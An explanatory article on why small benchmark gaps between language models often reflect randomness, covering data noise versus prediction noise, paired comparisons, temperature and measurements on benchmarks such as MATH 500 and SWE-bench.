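# Why small benchmark gaps between language models are often due to randomness in their answers

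## The two sources of chance in a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually report one number per model, the percentage of questions it got right. Announcements of new models list these percentages side by side, and readers tend to assume that the model with the higher number is better.

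Suppose model A scores 54% on a benchmark of 100 questions and model B scores 56%. Model B may well be more capable, but the two-point gap could also be due to chance. The benchmark's makers could have chosen a different 100 questions of the same kind, and the ones they chose may happen to favor model B. A language model can also answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so model A might score higher if both models answered the same 100 questions again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the error from the choice of questions *data noise* and the error from varying answers *prediction noise*. Together they make up the *total noise*.

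When the gap between two similar models is small, prediction noise is often the larger source of error in that gap, because both models answer the same questions and most of the error from the choice of questions cancels. In a single model's score, that error doesn't cancel and is often larger than the prediction noise.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text including that token, so an early pick can change everything that follows. For example, on a mathematics problem, a model might give probability 0.7 to a token that begins a sound method and 0.3 to a token that begins a shortcut.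 If the sound method always leads to the right answer and the shortcut never does, the model's *success chance* on that problem, the probability of getting it right on one attempt, is 0.7.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they become about 0.60 and 0.40. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the answer the same every time.

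In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.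 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. A rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and change the model's accuracy.

Many users of current models cannot turn the temperature down. Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting from their requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quoted an error message indicating that the model accepted only the default value of 1.

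### Variance, standard error and the 5% convention

A *run* is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one answer per question. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The *variance* of this score, V, is its average squared distance from its mean. If the benchmark has N independently chosen questions, the *standard error* of the run's overall score is the square root of V/N. This is the typical size of the chance error, conveniently expressed in percentage points.

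A gap between two models has a standard error too. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the *z-score*. If two models are equally good and the benchmark has more than about 100 questions, chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1 in either direction about 32% of the time and beyond 1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when its z-score is beyond 1.96. They therefore accept a false alarm rate of about 5%, which means that among twenty independent comparisons of equally good models, one will on average look like a real difference.

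### Splitting the variance of one model's score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on a question as the sum of its average score over unlimited attempts and a random part that averages zero. For right-or-wrong scoring, the average score is the probability that the model answers correctly, u. The random part is 1 − u when the model answers correctly, which happens with probability u, and −u when it answers wrongly, which happens with probability 1 − u. The average square of the random part is therefore u(1 − u)² + (1 − u)u², which simplifies to u(1 − u). This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 0.09 when u is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero for a question the model always or never gets right.

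Let m be the model's mean success chance over all questions. The distance of a single score from m is the distance from m to u plus the random part. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross-term, and the cross-term drops out on average, because the random part averages zero on every question. What remains is the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of success chances + average of u(1 − u)

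The data variance is the variance of u, the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. It measures how unevenly the model does across questions. The prediction variance is the average of u(1 − u) over the questions.

Suppose that, on the same 100-question benchmark, model A has a 0.9 chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, a 0.5 chance on each of another 30, and a 0.1 chance on each of the remaining 30.

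| Questions | Success chance u | Squared distance from the mean, 0.54 | u(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.1296 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.1936 | 0.09 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.54 | 0.110 | 0.138 |

The total variance is 0.110 + 0.138 = 0.248. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for model A's underlying ability on questions of this kind, 1.96 standard errors either side of its score, is therefore about 44% to 64%. Prediction noise alone has a standard error of 3.7 points and data noise alone has one of 3.3. The total is less than the sum of the two because only the variances add. The 30 questions in the middle row account for more than half of the prediction variance and almost none of the data variance.

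An *unpaired comparison* treats the scores of models A and B as if they came from separate sets of questions. Adding the variances of the two scores gives a standard error of about 7.0 points for the gap. The two-point gap then has a z-score of 0.28, and model B would need a lead of nearly 14 points to pass 1.96. This overstates the lead needed when both models answered the same questions. A *paired comparison* accounts for the shared questions by using the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

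With right-or-wrong scoring, the total variance is always m(1 − m), here 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The spread of the success chances around their mean m affects only how that total splits into data variance and prediction variance. It is all data variance if a model always solves 54 of the questions and never solves the other 46, and all prediction variance if the model's success chance is 0.54 on every question. Real benchmarks lie in between, and two with the same average score can have different splits. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, the other of logical arguments to be judged valid or invalid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts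 at the same table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another.

One run is thus enough to calculate the total noise, but separating its two sources requires repeated answers to the same questions, because a single right answer looks the same whether the model had a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of success. Public data often lack these repeats. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,859 attempts at agent tasks, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. They had so few repeated attempts with the same task, model and scaffold that they could not distinguish an advantage specific to one such combination from randomness in the outcome.

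The decomposition also explains why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise, even where a developer allows it. Miller considers a true-or-false benchmark on which success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. At temperature 0, every success chance above one half becomes 1 and every one below it becomes 0. The prediction variance falls to 0, but the data variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Lowering the temperature also measures the model at a setting its users may never choose, and it can change the expected score. In Miller's other example, where success chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the same change raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

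### When the choice of questions counts as error

Whether the error bar should include data noise depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know only how well a model does on exactly these 100 questions can ignore it. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important unsolved problems, where solving the listed items is itself the goal. Most claims about benchmarks are broader. A score on 100 mathematics problems interests people because of what it suggests about other mathematics problems, so chance in which problems were selected is a source of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST's announcement summarizes, calls performance on the given questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models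 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Repeating the run does not reveal data noise, because the questions stay the same. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Both give the same answers every time, so every rerun shows the same two-question lead. But if each model's correct answers fall on questions at random, the number it gets right would typically change by about five on a new set of 100 questions.

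Only adding questions reduces data noise. Averaging more and more answers to the same 100 questions would shrink model A's prediction noise from 3.7 points toward zero, but its data noise would stay at 3.3 points. Using 400 questions of the same mix would instead halve both kinds of noise and reduce the total standard error to 2.5 points.

All of this treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool. Miller describes the pool as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and the makers of real benchmarks select and filter their questions rather than drawing them at random. The questions may also not be independent. The reading test DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may miss all of them. Questions grouped this way provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When Miller allowed for the grouping in results from Anthropic's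 models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

### How the distinction reached language models

Hardy and colleagues split the variance of a test score by source, a method they trace to generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972. In that tradition, the analyst decides what the score should measure before sorting the variation into signal and error. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that advantage is signal for a buyer choosing the complete system but error in a ranking of the models by themselves. Adding more tasks does not remove this kind of error. On the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

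Prediction noise was rarely a concern in earlier machine learning. A classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into categories, normally returns the same best guess every time it receives the same photograph. The remaining uncertainty was whether a different test set would have given a different result, so error analysis concentrated on the test set. Wang adds that prediction noise is also hard to observe directly in most other sciences. A person cannot forget an exam question and answer it afresh, but a language model can do so a thousand times.

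Miller applied the law of total variance to language models in November 2024 and recommended drawing several answers per question where the prediction variance is large. But the article's examples used two fictional models and assumed spreads of success chances, and Wang points out that it gave no data on how much the repeated answers would help. The relative size of the two parts of the variance on real benchmarks was still an open question, and Wang measured both across more than 100,000 pairs of models.

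## Theory: what cancels when two models answer the same questions

The unpaired comparison of models A and B gave a standard error of 7.0 points for the gap between them, which is too large because both models answered the same questions. Wang explains this with exams. If model B scores 60% on last year's exam and model A scores 50% on this year's, last year's questions may simply have been easier. If both take the same exam, an easy question helps both, so the same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better.

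Both models answer the same questions, but the software picks the tokens of each model's answers separately, so luck in one model's answers does not offset luck in the other's.

### The variance of a gap

Suppose each model answers one question from the pool once. The difference between their scores is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

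Cov(A, B), the *covariance*, is the average of the product of the two scores minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. An unpaired comparison treats it as zero.

If model A answers a question correctly with probability u and model B with probability v, both are right with probability u × v, because their answers are independent once the question is fixed. The product of their right-or-wrong scores is 1 when both are right and 0 otherwise, so its expected value on that question is also u × v. Over all questions, the covariance of the scores is therefore the average of u × v minus the product of the two models' mean success probabilities. This equals the covariance of u and v, so the randomness in the answers adds nothing to it. Miller uses the same step, noting that the random parts of the two models' scores are uncorrelated.

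Splitting Var(A) and Var(B) into their data and prediction parts, and subtracting the covariance, gives

variance of the gap = variance of (u − v) + average of u(1 − u) + average of v(1 − v)

The variance of (u − v) is the data variance of the gap. The two averages are the prediction variances of the two models, and comparing the models on the same questions does not reduce them. For a benchmark of N questions, each term is divided by N.

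The data noise in a gap therefore depends on how much the difference between the two models' chances of success varies from question to question, not on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the models are equally good overall, a question that each has a 0.1 chance of solving adds nothing to the data variance of the gap, even though it adds a good deal to the data variance of each score.

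*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) derives Miller's paired standard error in a different way, by treating each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all models share, and a remainder. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question removes the question effect. The remainder includes both the randomness in the answers and any tendency of one model to do unusually well on a particular question.

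The analysis has to adjust for each question individually. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. When the analysis allowed only for differences between subjects, the standard error of a gap between two models was about 1.6 points, close to the figure from an unpaired comparison. It fell to 1.3 points when the analysis also allowed for differences between individual questions.

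### Two models with identical success chances

Suppose model B has the same chance of success as model A on each of the 100 questions, so neither model is better on any question. Multiplying the two models' chances gives the probability of each joint result.

| Questions | Success chance of each model | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
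| 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.54 | 0.402 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.322 |

On average, both models get the same question right 40.2% of the time. If their successes were unrelated, this would happen 0.54 × 0.54, or 29.2%, of the time. The difference, 0.110, is the covariance of their scores, and it equals the data variance of each model's score. The data variance of the gap is therefore 0.110 + 0.110 − 2 × 0.110 = 0.

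The prediction variance of the gap is 0.138 + 0.138 = 0.276. Dividing by the 100 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 in the unpaired analysis. Pairing has removed all the data noise, but two equally good models still typically finish several points apart. With a single run each, they would tie about 8% of the time and differ by two points or more about 78% of the time. Model B's two-point lead has a z-score of 0.38, and a z-score above 1.96 would require a lead of more than 10 points.

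Counting disagreements gives the same standard error. On average, only one model is right on 27.6 questions, and the gap is the number only B gets right minus the number only A gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the typical size of the gap is the square root of 27.6, or 5.3 questions. Wang shows that this calculation, the sign test, gives nearly the same answer as the paired variance when the gap is small. One run per model is therefore enough to estimate the total noise in a gap. As with a single score, separating data noise from prediction noise requires repeated answers to each question.

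The 5.3 points would also apply to someone interested only in these 100 questions. Variation between runs is the only sampling error in that case, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) notes for single scores on coding problems. The same is true for a gap between two models, however different they are.

### When the models share their random numbers

Pairing doesn't cancel prediction noise because the two models' answers to a question are sampled independently. An evaluator with enough control over the software can instead make the models share the random numbers that determine their choice of tokens, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two identical models that receive the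 same random numbers write identical answers, so the gap between them is always zero. Sharing random numbers doesn't change either model's expected score.

Sharing random numbers also helps when the models differ slightly. Suppose A answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. If they answer independently, the prediction variance of the difference in their scores is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. If they share random numbers, B is right whenever A is, and B alone is right in another 10% of cases, so the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

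When Corvelo Benz and colleagues used the same random numbers to generate answers from two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the comparison needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy on college computer science questions. The saving reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. Wang calls fixing the random seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. The Llama results are more favorable, but they come from models with the same vocabulary of tokens, and the method needs access to the models' token probabilities. It suits a developer comparing two versions of one model, but published scores from different companies come from independent answers.

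### The condition for prediction noise to dominate

Let both models have prediction variance P and data variance D, and let r be the correlation between their success chances across questions. An r of 1 means that the two sets of success chances rise and fall in perfect step, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation. The covariance of the success chances is then rD. The gap has prediction variance 2P and data variance 2D − 2rD, or 2D(1 − r). Prediction noise is larger than data noise when

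P/D > 1 − r

Prediction noise dominates the variance of one model's score when P/D > 1. The threshold for the gap between two models is lower when the models are similar. If r is 0.9, prediction noise dominates the gap when P is more than a tenth of D, even though data noise may account for 90% of the variance of each score.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated the share of one score's variance that comes from differences between problems, which is D/(D + P) in the terms used here. They used public records in which two Llama-3 models had answered each problem up to 10,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The last two columns are calculated from this share, assuming that the second model in the comparison has the same P and D.

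| Benchmark and model | Data share of one score's variance | P/D | Prediction noise dominates the gap if |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 1.13 | r is zero or above |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.41 | 1.44 | r is zero or above |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.48 | 1.08 | r is zero or above |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | r is above 0.36 |

The shares are uncertain. In the top three rows, the 95% confidence interval includes one half, so we can't tell which kind of noise is larger in the model's own score. For the 70B model on MATH, the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.66, so data noise is clearly larger. But even at 0.66, an r of 0.5 would be enough to make prediction noise the larger part of a gap.

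The correlation r is between the two models' success chances, which can't be observed directly. The correlation between their actual scores is lower because their answers are partly random. When each model answers each question once, the score correlation is r × D/(D + P). In the example with identical success chances, r is 1, but the score correlation is only 0.110/0.248, or 0.44. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of frontier models on popular benchmarks. To the extent that those scores come from single answers, even a correlation in the middle of that range could come from two models whose success chances are perfectly correlated.

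### Wang's Beta model and the rule of thumb

P depends on how success chances vary across questions. Wang models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density at u is proportional to u^(a−1) × (1 − u)^(b−1), where a and b are parameters, and its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are both below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, so most questions are either very easy or very hard for the model.

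Wang sets a = p and b = 1 − p, where p is the language model's mean success chance, so p is the only parameter to estimate. With p = 0.5, about a fifth of the questions have a success chance below 0.1, another fifth have one above 0.9, and only 13% have one between 0.4 and 0.6. Wang also assumes that both language models have the same success chance on each question, so the gap between them has no data noise.

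What remains is the average of 2u(1 − u). For any Beta distribution, the average of u(1 − u) is

ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

With a = p and b = 1 − p, this is p(1 − p)/2. Each of the two language models contributes that amount, so the variance of the gap is p(1 − p).

This is also the total variance of one model's right-or-wrong score. Wang's rule of thumb is therefore that the standard error of a gap is close to that of a single score, the square root of p(1 − p)/N. An unpaired comparison would multiply that by the square root of 2. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, the rule gives a standard error of 3.9 points for two models that each solve about half the problems, so a lead must be about 7.7 points to be significant at the usual level. The unpaired figures are 5.5 and 10.8. Wang finds that the rule fits most pairs of models on real benchmarks reasonably well.

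In Wang's model, the variance of one score is half data variance and half prediction variance. The gap between two scores has the same total variance, but all of it is prediction variance, because the data variance cancels and the prediction variance doubles.

The rule can also be stated without a Beta distribution. If two models' single-answer scores have the same variance V and correlate at c, the variance of the gap is 2V(1 − c). This equals V when c is one half, the midpoint of the range Anthropic reports. At a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error would be 18% larger than the rule gives, and at 0.7 it would be 23% smaller. For the small models that Mandujano Reyes compared, which scored only 24% to 29% on MMLU-Pro, the standard error of a gap was 1.3 points, about 12% larger than the average standard error of their individual scores.

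### Other spreads of success chances

Wang sets the parameters so that a + b = 1. If this sum varies, the total noise can stay the same while its make-up changes. This follows arithmetically from the Beta model and is not a published finding.

Write s for a + b. A small s means that success chances crowd toward 0 and 1, and a large s means that they cluster around the mean. As Bay and Yearick note, the data share of a score's variance under a Beta distribution is 1/(s + 1). It follows that

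D = p(1 − p)/(s + 1)

P = p(1 − p) × s/(s + 1)

P/D is therefore simply s, and prediction noise dominates the gap when s is greater than 1 − r. Adding 2P and 2D(1 − r) gives the total:

variance of the gap = 2p(1 − p) × [1 − r/(s + 1)]

This equals p(1 − p), as in the rule of thumb, whenever s = 2r − 1. Wang's model, with r = 1 and s = 1, is one of many that meet this condition.

| r | s | Prediction share of the gap's variance | Data share |
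|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% | 25% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

All six rows have the same total noise, so a standard error that matches the rule of thumb is not evidence that prediction noise dominates. The gap may be due entirely to chance in the answers, entirely to the choice of questions, or to any mix of the two.

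This may help explain why Wang found similar total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, even though data noise was the larger part at 0.2 and prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8. Lowering the temperature tends to reduce s, as in Miller's true-or-false example. It can also reduce r by magnifying small differences between models. For example, if A has a 0.55 chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly and B has a 0.45 chance, A is always right at temperature 0 and B is always wrong. The total hardly changes if r and s fall together in roughly the right proportion, though they need not do so.

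The total also changes only moderately when r and s depart from s = 2r − 1. The values of P/D in the Llama-3 data range from 0.64 to 1.44. For s in that range and r between 0.5 and 1, the standard error of the gap stays between 0.88 and 1.26 times the value from the rule. Similarity between the models does not reduce prediction noise, which limits the effect of even large differences in r.

Some benchmarks fall outside these limits. When models guess at random on questions with four options, each model has a 0.25 chance of answering each question correctly. Data variance is then zero, and the variance of the gap is twice p(1 − p), so the rule gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.41. Wang observes noise close to this higher level on guessable benchmarks such as MMLU when models score near chance.

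Questions that no model can solve have the opposite effect. Wang suggests giving them a success chance of exactly 0 and applying the Beta distribution only to the rest. If a fifth of the questions are impossible and two similar models average 50% overall, their mean on the remaining questions is 62.5%. The variance of the gap is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.19, instead of the 0.25 that the rule predicts, so the standard error is 13% lower.

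### What has to be measured

The derivation holds for any two models that answer independently, but it doesn't give values for r and s, so data noise could still dominate every gap on some benchmark. If both models are deterministic, any chance error in the gap comes from the choice of questions. If only one is deterministic, the gap still includes the other model's prediction noise. When one model's success chances are much more spread out than the other's, some data noise remains even when r is 1.

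The theory also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark has the same noise level for every pair of models. Some leaderboards compute error bars by comparing every model with a fixed baseline. Wang points out that if two similar models both differ greatly from the baseline, the error in each model's comparison with the baseline can be much larger than the error in the gap between the two models. Whether one error bar can serve a whole leaderboard depends on how much r and s vary from pair to pair.

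Related questions, such as those about one reading passage, add to the data noise in a gap if they all favor the same model. Miller's formula for grouped questions accounts for this by using the differences between the two models' scores within each group. If both models have the same chance of success on each question, grouping adds no noise, because their answers to separate questions are independent.

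The balance may also change as models improve. When Wang fitted Beta distributions to groups of models with similar accuracy, a + b tended to be smaller for the more accurate groups, meaning that stronger models were more often nearly certain to get a question right or nearly certain to get it wrong. The ratio of prediction variance to data variance in a gap is s/(1 − r). If r stays at 0.8, the ratio is 5 when s is 1, but falls to 1 when s is 0.2 and to one half when s is 0.1. Prediction noise would remain dominant as s shrinks only if the models' chances of success became more alike.

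Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, is one possible cause of the shift. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question in MATH 500, a mathematics benchmark, and grouped the questions by how often the model had solved them before training. After training, success rates tended to hold or rise on the easier questions, at the expense of the hardest ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small model's success rates on the GSM8K training questions. The model had 360 million parameters. Two established training methods, GRPO and RLOO, pushed the rates toward 0 or 1, while the paper's new method, MaxRL, kept them spread out. Wang adds that distilled models, which learn from another model's output, tend to have less extreme success chances than other models of equal accuracy. Two models with equal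 scores can therefore have quite different amounts of prediction noise.

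## Measurements across all pairs of models

How much each source of noise contributes to the error in a gap depends on how models' chances of success vary across real questions, and this variation has to be measured. In a December 2025 study, Wang compared every pair of models that had answered the same benchmark, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. An earlier project, *Eval-Arena*, had compared thousands of pairs and listed, for each benchmark, the smallest lead that was statistically significant and the largest that was not. Wang's study also separates prediction noise from data noise.

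Each record in Wang's code repository lists a benchmark, a model, a question, the number of attempts, and the number of correct answers. The number of attempts varies widely.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Models | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short programming problems | 164 | 49 open models | About 1,100 for most models |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | Open models | About 1,100 for most models |
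| MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | Open models | About 1,000 |
| CRUXEval | Reasoning about short programs | 800 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models | 10 for most models |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks in a computer terminal | 80 | 25 agents | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (leaderboard) | Bugs in real software | 500 | Agents | 1 |

The open models are mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and range from about half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion.

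The number of pairs overstates the study's size. A set of 150 models forms 11,175 pairs, but each model appears in 149 of them, so one model with unusual results affects many comparisons. The range of benchmarks and models is better evidence than the number of pairs. Wang left pairs out of the plots if their gap was more than five times its standard error, because the better model in those pairs is already clear.

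### From repeated answers to standard errors

For each model, the results form a table with one row per question and one column per answer, in which 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Wang's calculation for a gap amounts to five steps:

1. Average each model's K answers to each question. This estimates the model's success chance on that question.
2. Subtract one model's average from the other's on every question, and calculate the variance of these differences across questions. This is a first estimate of the gap's data variance.
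3. For each model, calculate how much the K answers to each question vary around their own average, and average this variance over all questions. The sum for the two models is a first estimate of the gap's prediction variance.
4. Divide each model's average variance from step 3 by K − 1, and add the two results. Subtract this amount from the data variance and add it to the prediction variance.
5. Divide each variance by N and take the square root to get the standard error.

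Step 4, the small-K correction, is necessary because the average of a few answers depends partly on luck. Suppose models A and B have the same chance of success on each question of the 100-question benchmark, so that the true data variance of their gap is zero. On a question where each has a 0.5 chance, A might get three of five answers right and B only two. Step 2 treats that difference as if the question favored A. The gap's prediction variance is 0.276, and with five answers per question, a fifth of it, 0.055, ends up in the estimate of data variance. This gives a data standard error of 2.3 points when the true value is zero.

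Adding more questions doesn't remove this bias, because each new question contributes the same amount. The correction divides by K − 1 instead of K because a few answers vary less around their own average than around the true chance of success.

Wang tested the correction on two models that had answered each MATH 500 question 1,000 times, treating the values computed from all those answers as the truth. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimate of the gap's data variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions resampled from the 500. The correction reduced the error to an acceptable level.

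If nearly all of the 70% was bias, a fifth of the two models' prediction variance was about 0.7 times the data variance. The prediction variance was then about 3.5 times the data variance, and the prediction standard error was about 1.9 times the data standard error.

In simulations with known noise levels, Wang's estimates had a typical relative error below 25% with 100 questions and below 13% with 400. For gaps, the error was below 10% for the total variance and the prediction variance. Data variance was the hardest to estimate because it tends to be the smallest part of a gap's variance, so published figures for it are less certain than those for the other two.

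Comparing a model with itself needs a further adjustment. Using the same set of answers on both sides understates the difference between two fresh runs, because each answer always agrees with itself.

When each model has answered each question only once, the gap's total variance is a + b − (a − b)², where a is the share of questions that only A got right and b the share that only B got right. Wang shows that the *bootstrap* gives the same result. This widely used method recalculates the gap on many random samples of N questions from the benchmark, allowing repeats within each sample, and measures how much the gap varies.

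### Which questions each model gets right

Wang's heatmaps show why pairing removes so much data noise. Each row is a question, ordered from easiest to hardest, and each column is a model, positioned by overall accuracy. The color shows how often the model answered that question correctly. Neighboring columns look similar because models of similar accuracy succeed and fail on much the same questions, which Wang attributes to similar training data and methods. The pattern is clear on MATH 500, where each cell averages about 1,000 answers. It is noisier but still visible on SWE-bench Verified, where each cell holds a single answer.

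The MATH 500 heatmap also shows that weak models rarely have a success chance of exactly zero. When the best model solves a question nine times out of ten, a much weaker model usually solves it at least occasionally in 1,000 attempts. A single right answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Wang found enough inconsistency in every pair that one model could beat the other on two hard questions and lose to it on two easy ones.

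### Total noise is predictable

The total noise in a gap depends mainly on the models' accuracy and the number of questions. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the standard errors Wang measured closely follow the Beta model's curve. For two models that each solve about half of the 500 tasks, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead must be at least about 4.4 points to be significant at the usual level.

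Wang also found almost no pairs that would surprise someone who used one error bar for all models of similar accuracy. This result has broad support because measuring it takes only one answer per question, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the noise comes from the answers or the questions.

### MATH 500 and CRUXEval

Using repeated answers to MATH 500 questions, Wang found that for gaps between different finished models, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. Data noise therefore typically accounts for less than a fifth of the total variance. There is little doubt about this split for these models because each question has about 1,000 answers.

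Results were more mixed on CRUXEval, where a model must work out what a short program returns for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. At a temperature of 0.8, prediction noise was the larger part of the gaps between models. At 0.2, this was true only when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The project site's figures for single models help explain the difference. The table below covers the task of finding an input. All noise figures are standard errors in percentage points. The last column uses the condition P/D > 1 − r, on the assumption that the other model in the comparison has the same amount of each kind of noise.

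| Model | Temperature | Score | Data noise | Prediction noise | Prediction noise dominates the gap if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 0.2 | 69.8% | 1.6 | 0.45 | r is above 0.92 |
| GPT-4, answer only | 0.8 | 68.0% | 1.5 | 0.75 | r is above 0.75 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.2 | 75.5% | 1.2 | 0.93 | r is above 0.40 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.8 | 73.7% | 1.2 | 1.0 | r is above 0.31 |
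| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 0.2 | 50.3% | 1.3 | 1.2 | r is above 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 0.8 | 44.3% | 1.1 | 1.4 | r is zero or above |

When GPT-4 gives only an answer at the lower temperature, prediction noise would dominate the gap between it and another model only if the two were extremely similar. A moderate correlation is enough when GPT-4 reasons first, probably because long reasoning involves many small random choices that can change the result.

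Wang found that prediction noise tends to exceed data noise across benchmarks at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, which are more natural settings for these models. On CRUXEval, the total noise in a gap was about the same at both temperatures, but Wang says more data is needed to tell whether this always holds.

### Checkpoints of related training runs

Developers often compare *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Wang's project site summarizes results for 150 checkpoints of related training runs on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with 731 tasks. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

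| Quantity | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total noise in one score | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Data noise in one score | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Total noise in a gap | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Data noise in a gap | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, data noise makes up about two-thirds of the variance of a single checkpoint's score. When two of these checkpoints are compared on the same questions, data noise makes up about 1% of the variance of the gap between their scores on Verified and 3% on Pro. For this much of the data noise to cancel, the checkpoints' chances of success must correlate across questions at about 0.99 on Verified and 0.98 on Pro.

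In these figures, the data standard error of a gap is about 1/9 of the prediction standard error on SWE-bench Verified and about 1/6 on SWE-bench Pro. The paper gives about 1/6 for SWE-bench Verified, but that ratio is for training curves from two runs that started at the same checkpoint, while the site's figures summarize pairs from the whole set of 150. With either ratio, data noise accounts for less than 3% of the variance of a gap on SWE-bench Verified.

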